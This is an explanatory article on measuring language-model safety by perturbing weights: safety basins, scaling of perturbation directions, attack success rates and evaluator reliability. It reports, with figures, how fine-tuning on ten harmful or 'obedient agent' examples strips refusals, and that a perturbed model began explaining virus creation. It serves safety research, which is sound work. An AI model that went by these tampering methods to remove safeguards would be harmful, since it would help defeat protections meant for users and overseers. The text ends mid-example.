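# Measuring the safety of language models by perturbing their weights

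## What it means to probe safety in weight space

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small chat model from Meta often used in this research, has about seven billion of them. Weight-space probing tests a model's safety by changing the weights slightly and checking, after each change, whether the model still refuses requests for dangerous or illegal help. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed the technique as a way to estimate how easily further training will break a model's refusals, before that training is done.

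Weight space is a space in the geometric sense. Two numbers specify a point on a map, three specify a point in a room, and the weights of a seven-billion-weight model specify a point in a space of seven billion dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but distance and direction keep their ordinary meanings in it. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the whole list of weights, and therefore for the model's position. Changing the weights moves the model from θ to another point. This move, called a perturbation, has a direction (which weights change, and in what proportion to one another) and a length (how much they change overall).

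### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. The resulting pretrained model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. They then train it further to follow instructions and decline harmful ones, a stage known as alignment. In instruction tuning, the model trains on sample requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. For some requests, the preferred answer is a refusal. Llama-2-7b-Chat went through both procedures, including several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback on safety data.

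Both procedures change the weights that also encode the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, rather than adding a separate filter. Any later training that changes those weights may therefore change the model's refusals too.

Fine-tuning is later training of this kind. A company that wants a model to answer questions about its own products, say, collects a few hundred examples and trains a finished model on them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the process as a search for a change in the weights, Δθ, that minimizes

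Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in the i-th example, sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), and aᵢ is the answer the trainer wants. The expression p(…; θ + Δθ) is the probability that the model with the new weights gives that answer. The sum falls as the wanted answers become more probable, so the search looks for a Δθ that raises their probability. The formula has no separate term for refusals, so the search does nothing to preserve them unless the examples include some.

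### Counting refusals

Researchers usually measure how much fine-tuning has damaged a model's safety with the attack success rate (ASR). A tester sends the model a fixed set of harmful requests, and a person or a program judges each answer. The ASR is the percentage of requests that the model failed to refuse.

The word "attack" fits research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, a test set that includes 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions, and counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. Researchers also use the word for tests that make harmful requests directly, without any trick, as most measurements in weight space do.

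Qi and colleagues used a measure similar to ASR. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers graded 5. It is stricter than a count of non-refusals because a weak or useless answer may get a lower grade.

### Ten examples

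Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models: Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are secret but which customers could fine-tune by uploading data. They tried three kinds of data. The first paired explicitly harmful requests with compliant answers. The second, which they called identity-shifting, was only implicitly harmful. Its ten conversations contained no explicitly toxic content but trained the model to take on the persona of an "absolutely obedient agent". The third consisted of everyday instructions and answers from two public collections, Alpaca and Dolly.

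| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

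(The starting figures vary within a column because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents. On Llama-2-7b-Chat it took five gradient steps (successive adjustments of the weights), whereas safety training uses thousands or millions of data points. The harmful requests in the test did not overlap with those in the training data, so the models had become generally compliant rather than just memorizing ten bad answers. The benign rows show a smaller effect, though perhaps a more awkward one, since people who fine-tune on benign data don't intend to weaken the model's safety and may never check whether they have.

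These results are from 2023 and cover models that are now old, but newer open-weight models show the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them, including Qwen3 models. For every model, it found at least one form of tampering that removed most of the safeguards with little loss of general ability.

Even benign data can still weaken a model's safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised its ASR from 6.2% to 75.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's ASR rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. The training method matters a good deal. With LoRA, which uses less compute and confines the change in the weights to a small subspace, the same 100 examples left both models below 5%, although 5,000 examples brought the Llama model to 44.8%.

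Another comparison in the same experiments shows why a new kind of safety measurement would be useful. Before the benign fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues gave each model extra safety training, using 256 examples in one version and about 10,000 in another. Both versions of both models then had an ASR of 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples had an ASR of 85.7%, worse than the original model, and the version with 10,000 had an ASR of 59.6%. For Qwen, both versions with extra safety training were worse than the original. These are averages over only two training runs, so small differences are weak evidence, but a perfect score before the benign fine-tuning clearly did not predict which models would remain safest after it.

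One way to test whether a model's safety survives fine-tuning is to fine-tune the model and check its behavior. But a developer who publishes weights cannot know what data other people will use, and trying the possibilities takes a lot of compute. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each of nine attacks, or 360 per model. A reliable measurement that required no training would be useful.

### Landscapes, from loss to safety

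The idea for such a measurement came from older research into why neural networks are trainable. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far a network's outputs are from the right ones. Every point in weight space has a loss, so one can think of the loss as the height of the ground at that point, and of training as a walk downhill. This ground is hard to plot because it has millions or billions of horizontal dimensions, and a plot can show only one or two of them.

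Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, avoided this problem by examining the loss along one line at a time. They computed the loss at points (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where θ₀ is a network's random starting weights and θ₁ its trained weights, and plotted it against α. The formula gives the starting network at α = 0, the trained network at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. In most of their networks, the loss fell smoothly along this line with no serious obstacle. If someone had known the right direction in advance, a crude search along the line would have achieved much of what training did.

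Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, adapted the approach to examine the surroundings of a single trained network. They plotted the loss along one or two random directions away from the network, rather than along a line to a second network. They also showed that such plots can easily mislead. In one experiment, a network trained on small batches of data appeared to sit in a wide valley and one trained on large batches in a narrow one. A routine change to the training settings altered the size of the weights and reversed this appearance, but the small-batch network still made fewer errors on new data. Once Li and colleagues scaled the random directions to the size of the weights, networks whose surroundings looked flatter in the plots did tend to perform better on new data.

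That last finding goes beyond describing the loss landscape and treats its shape as evidence about something else. Such inferences have a mixed record. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) confirmed the smooth slope reported in 2014 for small networks that read handwritten digits, but found that in larger, more modern settings the loss stays high until close to the end of the line. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the data, the starting weights and the training method, and concluded that the shape of the path did not indicate how the network's test accuracy would change. The plots were accurate, but the conclusions people had drawn from them about the success of training were doubtful.

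Peng and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, kept the geometry and replaced the loss with a measure of safety. Their definition is

f(α) = S(θ + αd)

and each symbol in it has a simple meaning:

- θ is the aligned model's weights, the point from which the probe starts.
- d is the direction of the move. It is a list of numbers as long as θ, one for each weight.
- α is a single number that sets how far to go along d. Negative values go the opposite way.
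- θ + αd is therefore a new model, with every weight shifted by α times the corresponding entry of d.
- S is a test that takes a model and returns a number. Peng and colleagues mostly used ASR, so that a lower S means a safer model.
- f(α) is the result of that test at distance α. Plotted against α, it gives the safety landscape along d.

At α = 0, the formula gives the ASR of the released model, which is what a conventional safety test measures. The rest of the curve adds information beyond that test.

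For a single model, Peng and colleagues drew the direction d at random from a Gaussian distribution and rescaled it to suit the weights. For two related models, such as an aligned model θ and a fine-tuned version θ′, they set d = θ′ − θ. The formula then reproduces the linear interpolation of 2014, because θ + α(θ′ − θ) equals (1 − α)θ + αθ′, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. Adding a second direction with its own multiplier produces a surface instead of a curve.

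The method involves no training. Peng and colleagues took 20 steps along a line and gave the model 80 requests at each step, so one curve requires about 1,600 short answers. The method also requires access to the weights, so outsiders can't use it to test models like GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Two claims

Peng and colleagues reported that an aligned model's safety stays nearly constant under small changes to its weights, and they called this region a safety basin. Because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, a small change in any direction had been expected to make the model much less safe. They drew two conclusions from their curves, which need separate treatment.

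The descriptive claim is that an aligned model remains about equally safe throughout some neighbourhood of its weights, meaning that f(α) stays close to f(0) when α is small. This claim does not cover fine-tuning. Researchers can check it by measuring more curves on other models, along other directions and with other tests of refusal.

The predictive claim is that the size or depth of that neighbourhood, measured before fine-tuning, shows how much harm fine-tuning will do. To make this prediction, Peng and colleagues condensed the curves into a score called VISAGE. They claimed that a model with a higher score is safer after fine-tuning, whatever data it is fine-tuned on.

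The descriptive claim does not imply the predictive one, even though fine-tuning is itself a perturbation. Fine-tuning takes the model from θ to θ + Δθ, and the probe takes it from θ to θ + αd. But training chooses Δθ to fit a set of examples, while a random d is unrelated to any examples. The model could therefore stay safe along every random direction tested and still become unsafe along the direction fine-tuning takes.

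Evidence for the predictive claim has to come from scoring a number of models, fine-tuning them all on the same data, and comparing the scores with the damage. The score also has to predict the damage better than the ASR at α = 0, the alternative that takes the least compute. That baseline was easy to beat in the experiments of Guo and colleagues.

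## Choosing the direction and length of a perturbation

The curve f(α) depends on the direction d and on how far α = 1 moves the weights. Peng and colleagues set that distance according to the size of the model's weights. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead add noise of the same typical size to every weight. Both papers report basins, but their horizontal axes use different units, and converting between them takes some care.

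### Building a perturbed model

Peng and colleagues make a randomly perturbed model in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for every weight from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The resulting list is d.
2. Scale d one layer at a time, so that its size in each layer matches the size of that layer's weights.
3. Multiply the scaled direction by α.
4. Add the result to the original weights and run the safety test on the new model.

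For the next point on the curve, the tester returns to the original weights and repeats the last two steps with another α. The formula for the scaling is

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖

where θᵢ is the weights of layer i and dᵢ is the matching part of d. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries, or length in the ordinary sense. Dividing dᵢ by its own norm gives it length 1, and multiplying by ‖θᵢ‖ gives it the length of the layer's weights.

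This gives α a simple meaning. At α = 0.1, the change to each layer is 10% as long as the layer itself, and the change to the whole model is 10% as long as the whole list of weights. (Papers also call this scaling "layer normalization", which is confusing because most language models contain an unrelated operation of the same name.)

### Why raw distances mislead

The scaling addresses a problem that appears even in a network with two weights. Suppose the network takes a number x and returns w₂ · max(0, w₁x). With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, an input of 1 gives an output of 1. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, the network gives the same output as before for every input. Adding 0.1 to each weight changes the first version's output for an input of 1 to 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, and the second's to 0.2 × 10.1 = 2.02. The second output rises about five times as much, so the second version looks more fragile, even though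 the two behaved identically before the change. If each weight instead increases by 10%, both versions return 1.21.

The function max(0, ·) is a rectifier, or ReLU, a common component of neural networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number c and dividing the second layer's by c does not change the function the network computes. If the loss has any curvature at a minimum, some choice of c makes the curvature in the steepest direction as large as one likes. Dinh and colleagues also proved that the volume of the flat region around a minimum cannot be used to rank these networks, because it is infinite at every minimum (leaving aside networks with an all-zero layer).

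Li and colleagues scaled their random directions for this reason, but more finely than Peng and colleagues did. They matched the size of the direction to the size of the network's weights separately for each filter, the group of weights that produces one neuron's output. Layer-wise scaling was less reliable when they tried it on an image classifier. In one case, it made a network look flatter than another that made fewer errors on new data. Layer-wise scaling uses a single norm for the whole layer, so it corrects for multiplying all the layer's weights by 10 but not for multiplying only the weights leading into one neuron by 10.

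### Transformers

Modern language models are transformers, and many of them, including Llama models, don't use the ReLU. Li and colleagues noted that the invariance they were correcting for "applies only to rectified networks", but transformers have other invariances. Attention, their central component, determines how much each word draws on the words before it. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for one word and a list called a key for another, and the product of the two sets the strength of the connection. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c therefore leaves every product unchanged, apart from rounding. The same rescaling works on a head's value and output weights, which determine what information it passes on, and on individual units of the feed-forward block, the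 other main component of a Llama-style layer.

Layer-wise scaling handles some of these cases. If every head in a layer has the same c, the whole query matrix grows by a factor of c and the whole key matrix shrinks by the same factor. Scaling the noise to each matrix's norm changes the noise by the same factors, so the perturbed model behaves as it would have without the rescaling. The correction fails if c differs between heads, because the heads with the largest weights mostly determine the matrix's norm, and noise scaled to that norm can be much larger than the weights of the smaller heads.

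Some weight changes more complex than multiplying by a single factor also leave a model's function unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that an attention head in its basic form keeps its function when any invertible matrix is inserted between query and key, or between value and output, as long as the matrix's inverse is inserted too. Such a matrix can stretch some of the head's dimensions and shrink others, which no single norm can detect. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) derives the full set of equivalent weights for grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. Each group has one freely chosen invertible matrix for its queries and keys and another for its values and outputs. Rotary position embedding, which Llama models use to track word order, rules out many of the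 query-key changes but none of the value-output ones. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) points out that the normalization operations inside a transformer add further scaling symmetries.

For transformers, layer-wise scaling is a partial fix because it removes differences in the overall size of a matrix but leaves differences within the matrix. Someone could rescale the heads of a released model unevenly and change its measured basin without changing its answers. Ordinary training may or may not produce differences large enough to matter. One way to find out would be to apply several such rescalings to one model and measure how far its safety curve moves.

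### The same noise for every weight

Chen and colleagues skip the scaling step. They draw d from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, multiply it by α and add it to the weights. Their α is therefore the standard deviation of the noise on each weight, which they also write as σ. They say that a model has a σ-basin on a benchmark if

S(θ) − E[S(θ + ε)] ≤ τ

Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, E[…] is the average over many draws of ε, and τ is a small tolerance. S is a benchmark score between 0 and 1, where higher is better, unlike ASR.

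Converting σ into a distance takes one line. The squared length of the noise is the sum of n squared random numbers, each equal to σ² on average, so the length is close to σ√n. For seven billion weights and σ = 0.003,

0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.003 × 83,666 ≈ 251

Chen and colleagues give 250.99 as the size of the safety basin of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Individual draws of the noise have almost exactly this length, varying by only about 0.002, because the unusually large and unusually small changes among so many weights offset each other. In practice, Gaussian noise with a given σ therefore moves the model a nearly fixed distance, even though each weight's change is random.

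The value of σ is less certain than the arithmetic. In their main example, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 as the noise level at which Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9. In an appendix, they give σ = 0.03 for what appears to be the same result, which would make the basin ten times as wide, at about 2,510. The smaller value fits better with the same model's score on a coding benchmark, which falls to zero by σ = 0.006. They also use the smaller value when they compare the basin with fine-tuning distances.

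### Comparing the two scales

Peng and colleagues' basins extend to some fraction of α = 0.5, and Chen and colleagues' to values around σ = 0.003. It would be wrong to conclude that the first are over a hundred times as wide. A layer-wise scaled perturbation has length α‖θ‖, and unscaled noise has length σ√n. Setting the two equal gives

α = σ / (‖θ‖ / √n)

The quantity in brackets is the root-mean-square weight, which is roughly the size of a typical weight in the model. Converting one scale into the other requires this value. The table uses three invented values to show how much it affects the conversion.

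| Root-mean-square weight | σ = 0.003 has the same length as | α = 0.5 has the same length as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | α = 0.30 | σ = 0.005 |
| 0.02 | α = 0.15 | σ = 0.010 |
| 0.04 | α = 0.075 | σ = 0.020 |

Anyone who has downloaded a model can compute the real value with a short program, and reporting it would make a paper's basins much easier to compare with those in other papers.

Two perturbations of equal length may not be equivalent, because they can spread the change differently across layers. Suppose a typical weight is 0.01 in one layer and 0.04 in another. Noise with σ = 0.003 changes the first layer by 30% of its length and the second by 7.5%, whereas layer-wise scaling changes both by the same percentage. A model with one very sensitive layer of small weights could therefore have a narrow basin under unscaled noise and a wide one under scaled noise.

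Unscaled noise has the advantage of treating every direction in weight space alike, which Chen and colleagues rely on to derive a mathematical limit on fine-tuning damage. But it does nothing to correct the rescaling problem, which affects any comparison between models whose weights differ in size.

### Landscapes in two dimensions

For a surface, the formula gains a second direction with its own multiplier, β:

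f(α, β) = S(θ + αd̂₁ + βd̂₂)

At Peng and colleagues' settings, a surface requires 32,000 answers, against 1,600 for a curve.

The two directions should be perpendicular (orthogonal), since otherwise a move along one axis is partly a move along the other. Random directions meet this condition almost perfectly without any adjustment. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. To compute it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two lengths. For random lists, the products are positive about as often as negative, and they mostly cancel. The typical size of the cosine, ignoring its sign, is

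√(2 / (πn))

or about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. The angle is then within roughly a thousandth of a degree of 90°. Layer-wise scaling gives some layers more influence on the total, but this makes little difference, because even a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has a typical cosine of only 0.0002. Peng and colleagues therefore scale their two random directions and leave the angle alone.

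A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the model's own weights because the weight space has so many dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding a perturbation half as long as a layer's weights (α = 0.5) makes the layer about √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12 times as long as the original. The perturbation hardly rescales the original weights and mostly adds a component unrelated to them. A random direction is also nearly perpendicular to the path of any particular fine-tuning run.

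Directions between trained models are different. Suppose θ′ and θ″ are two fine-tuned versions of the same model θ, so that d₁ = θ′ − θ and d₂ = θ″ − θ. If the two training sets overlap, the weights probably moved in partly the same way, and the directions may be far from perpendicular. Peng and colleagues correct this with the Gram-Schmidt method, which keeps d₁ as it is and subtracts from d₂ the part that lies along d₁:

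d̂₂ = d₂ − (d₁ᵀd₂ / ‖d₁‖²) d₁

The term d₁ᵀd₂ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of d₁ and d₂. Rescaling d̂₂ to the length of d₁ then makes one unit the same distance on both axes.

As a two-dimensional example, let d₁ = (2, 0) and d₂ = (3, 4). The sum of products is 6 and the squared length of d₁ is 4, so the method subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) from d₂. That leaves (0, 4), which rescaling shortens to (0, 2). On the plot, the first fine-tuned model lies at α = 1, β = 0. The second lies at α = 1.5, β = 2, because (3, 4) = 1.5 × (2, 0) + 2 × (0, 2). All three models are on the surface, but only θ and θ′ always lie on the horizontal axis. Peng and colleagues used a plot of this kind to show Llama-2-7b-Chat together with one version fine-tuned on harmful examples and another fine-tuned on a mix of harmful and safe examples.

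The unit of α also changes between the two kinds of plot. In a random landscape, α = 1 is a move as long as the whole weight vector. Between trained models, α = 1 is the distance that fine-tuning moved the weights, which may be tiny. Chen and colleagues measured a distance of 3.14 for one run on the Alpaca data, compared with their basin size of 251. To put different directions on one scale, they give fine-tuning and worst-case directions the length of a Gaussian vector, √n, before plotting.

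### Settings that change the picture

The formulas leave several choices to the tester, and some can change the apparent shape of a basin. One is whether to perturb every part of the model. Li and colleagues kept their networks' normalization parameters fixed when they plotted surfaces. Transformers have similar parameters. Each normalization step has a few thousand multipliers, which scale every signal that passes through it. Layer-wise scaling at α = 0.5 typically changes multipliers near 1 by about 0.5, while noise with σ = 0.003 barely changes them. Two testers who use the same formula may therefore get different curves if they treat these parameters differently.

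Peng and colleagues vary α from −0.5 to 0.5 because they found that models are completely broken once the perturbation exceeds half the norm of the weights. Any average over the curve depends on this range, since a wider one would include more broken models. Twenty steps across the range put neighbouring points about 0.05 apart, so the edge of a basin can be located only to within about 5% of the weight norm.

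Testing at widely spaced values of σ can also make a gradual decline look sudden. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B's coding ability at σ intervals of 0.0005. As σ rose from 0.003 to 0.006, the scores were 0.80, 0.74, 0.74, 0.54, 0.45, 0.11 and 0. Someone who had tested only at σ = 0, 0.003 and 0.006 would have seen scores of 0.88, 0.80 and 0, and might have reported a sudden collapse.

Positive and negative values of α need separate tests. A Gaussian distribution is as likely to produce −d as d, so the sign of α is arbitrary for a random direction, but the two sides of one curve can still differ. Peng and colleagues print answers from Llama-2-7b-Chat at several points along one random direction. At α = −0.25, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem about a company's spending and also began to explain how to create and distribute computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused the request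 about viruses but claimed that the arithmetic problem lacked information. These are single answers, but they show why results from one side can't be assumed to hold on the other. Chen and colleagues describe their curves as nearly symmetric and print only the positive half of the raw scores. When the direction runs from a model to its fine-tuned version, the sign has a definite meaning, because a negative α moves the model away from the fine-tuned version.

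Finally, some researchers add noise to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, rather than to its weights. Chen and colleagues work out the difference for a single layer with weights W and incoming activations h. Weight noise ε gives

(W + ε)h = Wh + εh

and the extra term has the same typical size in every output of the layer. A common form of activation noise multiplies each entry of h by 1 plus a random number ξ, which gives

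W(h ⊙ (1 + ξ)) = Wh + W(h ⊙ ξ)

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Here the extra term depends on W, so outputs with large weights receive more noise. There is also a difference in timing. A tester draws weight noise once and puts every request to the same altered model, whereas activation noise usually changes with each computation. The results of an activation-noise test therefore do not describe any single point in weight space, and one cannot read them as a point on the curve f(α).

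## Judging whether a perturbed model is still safe

The height of a safety curve at any α depends on which of the perturbed model's answers the tester counts as refusals. This is harder to decide than for an ordinary model, because changing the weights can damage a model's ability to use language as well as its ability to refuse, and a simple test may not be enough to distinguish the two.

### Getting the answers

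Peng and colleagues send each perturbed model the first 80 of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. One answer is worth 1.25 percentage points of ASR. If the 80 were a random sample, an ASR near 50% would have a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points, so small bumps on the steep part of a curve mean little.

The 80 requests are the first on the list, not a random sample, and they seem to draw more unsafe answers than the rest. Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a chat model built on Llama 2, failed to refuse 5.0% of the 80 (4 requests) and 2.5% of all 520 (13 requests). Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned Vicuna and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, and all six resulting models had a higher ASR on the 80 than on the 520, by 1.1 to 5.8 percentage points. Since every point on a curve uses the same 80 requests, using these 80 probably affects the curve's height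 more than its shape.

Each request reaches the model inside a chat template, the standard text a developer wraps around messages to mark where the user's turn ends and the answer begins. The template also includes the system prompt. Peng and colleagues normally use each model's default system prompt, and Llama 2's contains instructions to answer safely and lists kinds of content to avoid. The test therefore measures the weights and the system prompt together, and a different prompt can change the curve considerably.

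The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Chat software usually picks partly at random, so the model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Peng and colleagues remove this randomness by setting top-p to 0. This parameter limits the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p, so at 0 only the single most probable token is left, which is known as greedy decoding. Differences between the answers at two points on a curve therefore come from the weights rather than from random sampling.

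### Keywords, classifiers and judges

Keyword matching is the quickest way to judge answers. The tester lists phrases typical of refusals and counts any answer that contains none of them as a successful attack. The list in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", but also plain "As an", which would match a compliant answer containing the words "As an example". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses 30 such phrases to label about 215,000 answers, because the method is free and instantaneous and always gives the same result. The paper acknowledges that the method can mistake a compliant answer for a refusal if it contains one of the phrases, and can miss a refusal in unusual words.

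A second option is a classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 2, from Meta, has eight billion weights and also lists the categories of harm that an unsafe answer falls under. A third option is a judge, usually a large general-purpose model with written instructions for grading answers. Judges use different scoring rules. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* describes a GPT-4 judge that grades answers from 1 to 10 and counts only a 10 as a success. The evaluator in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives every refusal a zero and scores other answers by combining two ratings, each from 1 to 5.

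Peng and colleagues use keyword matching because it is the fastest method, and cite a user study by Qi and colleagues in which it flagged harmful content about as well as GPT-4. *JailbreakBench* (2024) found keyword matching much less accurate. Three experts labelled 200 jailbreak prompts and answers, agreeing with one another about 95% of the time. The keyword rule agreed with the expert labels in only 56.0% of cases, against 87.7% for Llama Guard 2. Keyword matching may do better in a safety landscape test, because *JailbreakBench* used jailbreaks, which can produce strange answers, and added 100 harmless examples. The keyword rule counts any ordinary helpful answer to a harmless question as a successful attack, but a landscape test contains no harmless questions.

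Peng and colleagues checked whether their basin depended on the keyword list by replacing it with Llama Guard 2, and again found a basin. They then replaced AdvBench with Qi and colleagues' harmful instructions and found similar shapes with both the keyword list and Llama Guard 2. The basin is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one list of phrases or one set of requests. These checks are less informative about what happens outside the basin, where the keyword list and Llama Guard 2 can make the same mistake.

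### Losing refusals and losing language

Gibberish doesn't contain refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", so keyword matching counts it as a successful attack. Peng and colleagues print Llama-2-7b-Chat's answers to the arithmetic problem and the request about computer viruses at five points, and these answers include clear examples of this. The last column shows the result of applying the keyword rule to the printed text.

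| α | Arithmetic question | Virus request | Keyword verdict on the virus request |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Disconnected words | Disconnected words | Successful attack |
| −0.25 | Correct | Fluent guidelines | Successful attack |
| 0 | Correct | Refusal | Refusal |
| 0.25 | Fluent, but claims information is missing | Refusal | Refusal |
| 0.5 | Stray letters and punctuation | Stray words and punctuation | Successful attack |

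Three of the five models fail the safety test, but only the one at α = −0.25 has stopped refusing and can still write coherently. Even its answer isn't obviously dangerous, because its guidelines for writing a virus begin by advising the reader to identify "the needs of the person or organization you are trying to help", which doesn't help anyone write one. ASR is supposed to detect the loss of refusal, but a judge that grades harmfulness might give this opening a low score.

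Peng and colleagues used 80 general questions from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, to find where language breaks down. They measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability and low when the text reads like ordinary prose. Along the direction they tested, perplexity stayed low until |α| exceeded about 0.4, even at points where the ASR was already high. The high ASR between the edge of the basin and |α| = 0.4 therefore seems to reflect a real loss of refusals. Beyond 0.4, which covers a fifth of the range from −0.5 to 0.5, it mostly reflects a model whose language has broken down.

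Perplexity is a rough guide to whether a model still works. Text that repeats one phrase endlessly can score well, and the model at α = 0.25 wrote fluent English but failed at simple arithmetic. The MT-Bench questions are also harmless, so the perplexity curve does not directly show how coherent the answers to the harmful requests were.

Replacing keywords with a classifier doesn't reliably solve the problem of gibberish. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and then tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests. Models trained on multiple-choice questions often replied with a single letter. Llama Guard 3, a later version of the classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. Qwen3-4B's measured harmfulness rose from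 27.0% to 48.7% after training on multiple-choice science questions. Across that model's checkpoints, harmfulness tended to rise with perplexity. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity next to a safety score.

The error is small when nearly all the answers make sense. For *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters checked a sample of answers from a refusal experiment. Of the 67 answers that Llama Guard 3 had flagged, both raters found only 4 (6%) incoherent. But almost all the answers in that sample were coherent, whereas a safety landscape runs from intact models to wrecked ones, so the error varies along the curve and is greatest at the ends. Sorting the answers at each point into refusals, coherent non-refusals and gibberish would remove much of the ambiguity.

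Keyword matching can also make a model look safer than it is. Peng and colleagues plotted the ASR along the line from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, to Llama-2-7b-Chat. They expected the pretrained model to have an ASR of 100%, but it was lower when they used the chat model's template. The pretrained model was repeating the system prompt, and the keyword detector counted the repeated text as a refusal. They caught this because they also tested the same line with a plain text-completion format.

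### How repeatable the scores are

Safety scores vary more than one might expect, even for coherent models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on the benign Alpaca and Dolly data. They trained each combination five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests with its own evaluator model. In the most extreme case, the Llama model trained for four passes through the Dolly data fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

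Fraser and colleagues also tested the same models five times with random sampling. The scores varied between runs, generally more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user for a racist request in one run and wrote racist abuse in another. Greedy decoding hides this variation without removing its cause, because it produces only one of the many answers a model might give.

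The choice of test can reverse a conclusion about safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems and found that it became safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on unambiguously harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset. Both results used Llama Guard 3 as the evaluator. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, two evaluators gave conflicting results. As training went on, Llama Guard 3 often recorded fewer harmful answers while the SORRY-Bench evaluator recorded more compliance.

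These discrepancies cast little doubt on the existence of a basin, since they are far smaller than a rise in ASR from near zero to near 100%. They matter more for comparisons between models, because a difference of five or ten points between two curves could come from the requests or the evaluator. It would be worth repeating such a comparison with different requests and evaluators before ranking the models.

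### How a smooth change becomes a step

Greedy decoding and pass/fail verdicts can also produce a flat-bottomed curve from a model that is changing steadily. Suppose a model begins every refusal with "I" and every compliant answer with "Sure", and no other first token has a realistic chance. Before computing probabilities, a language model gives each token a raw score. If the score of "I" exceeds that of "Sure" by m, the probability of "I" is

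1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

In the invented example below, a perturbation reduces this lead by 1 at every step.

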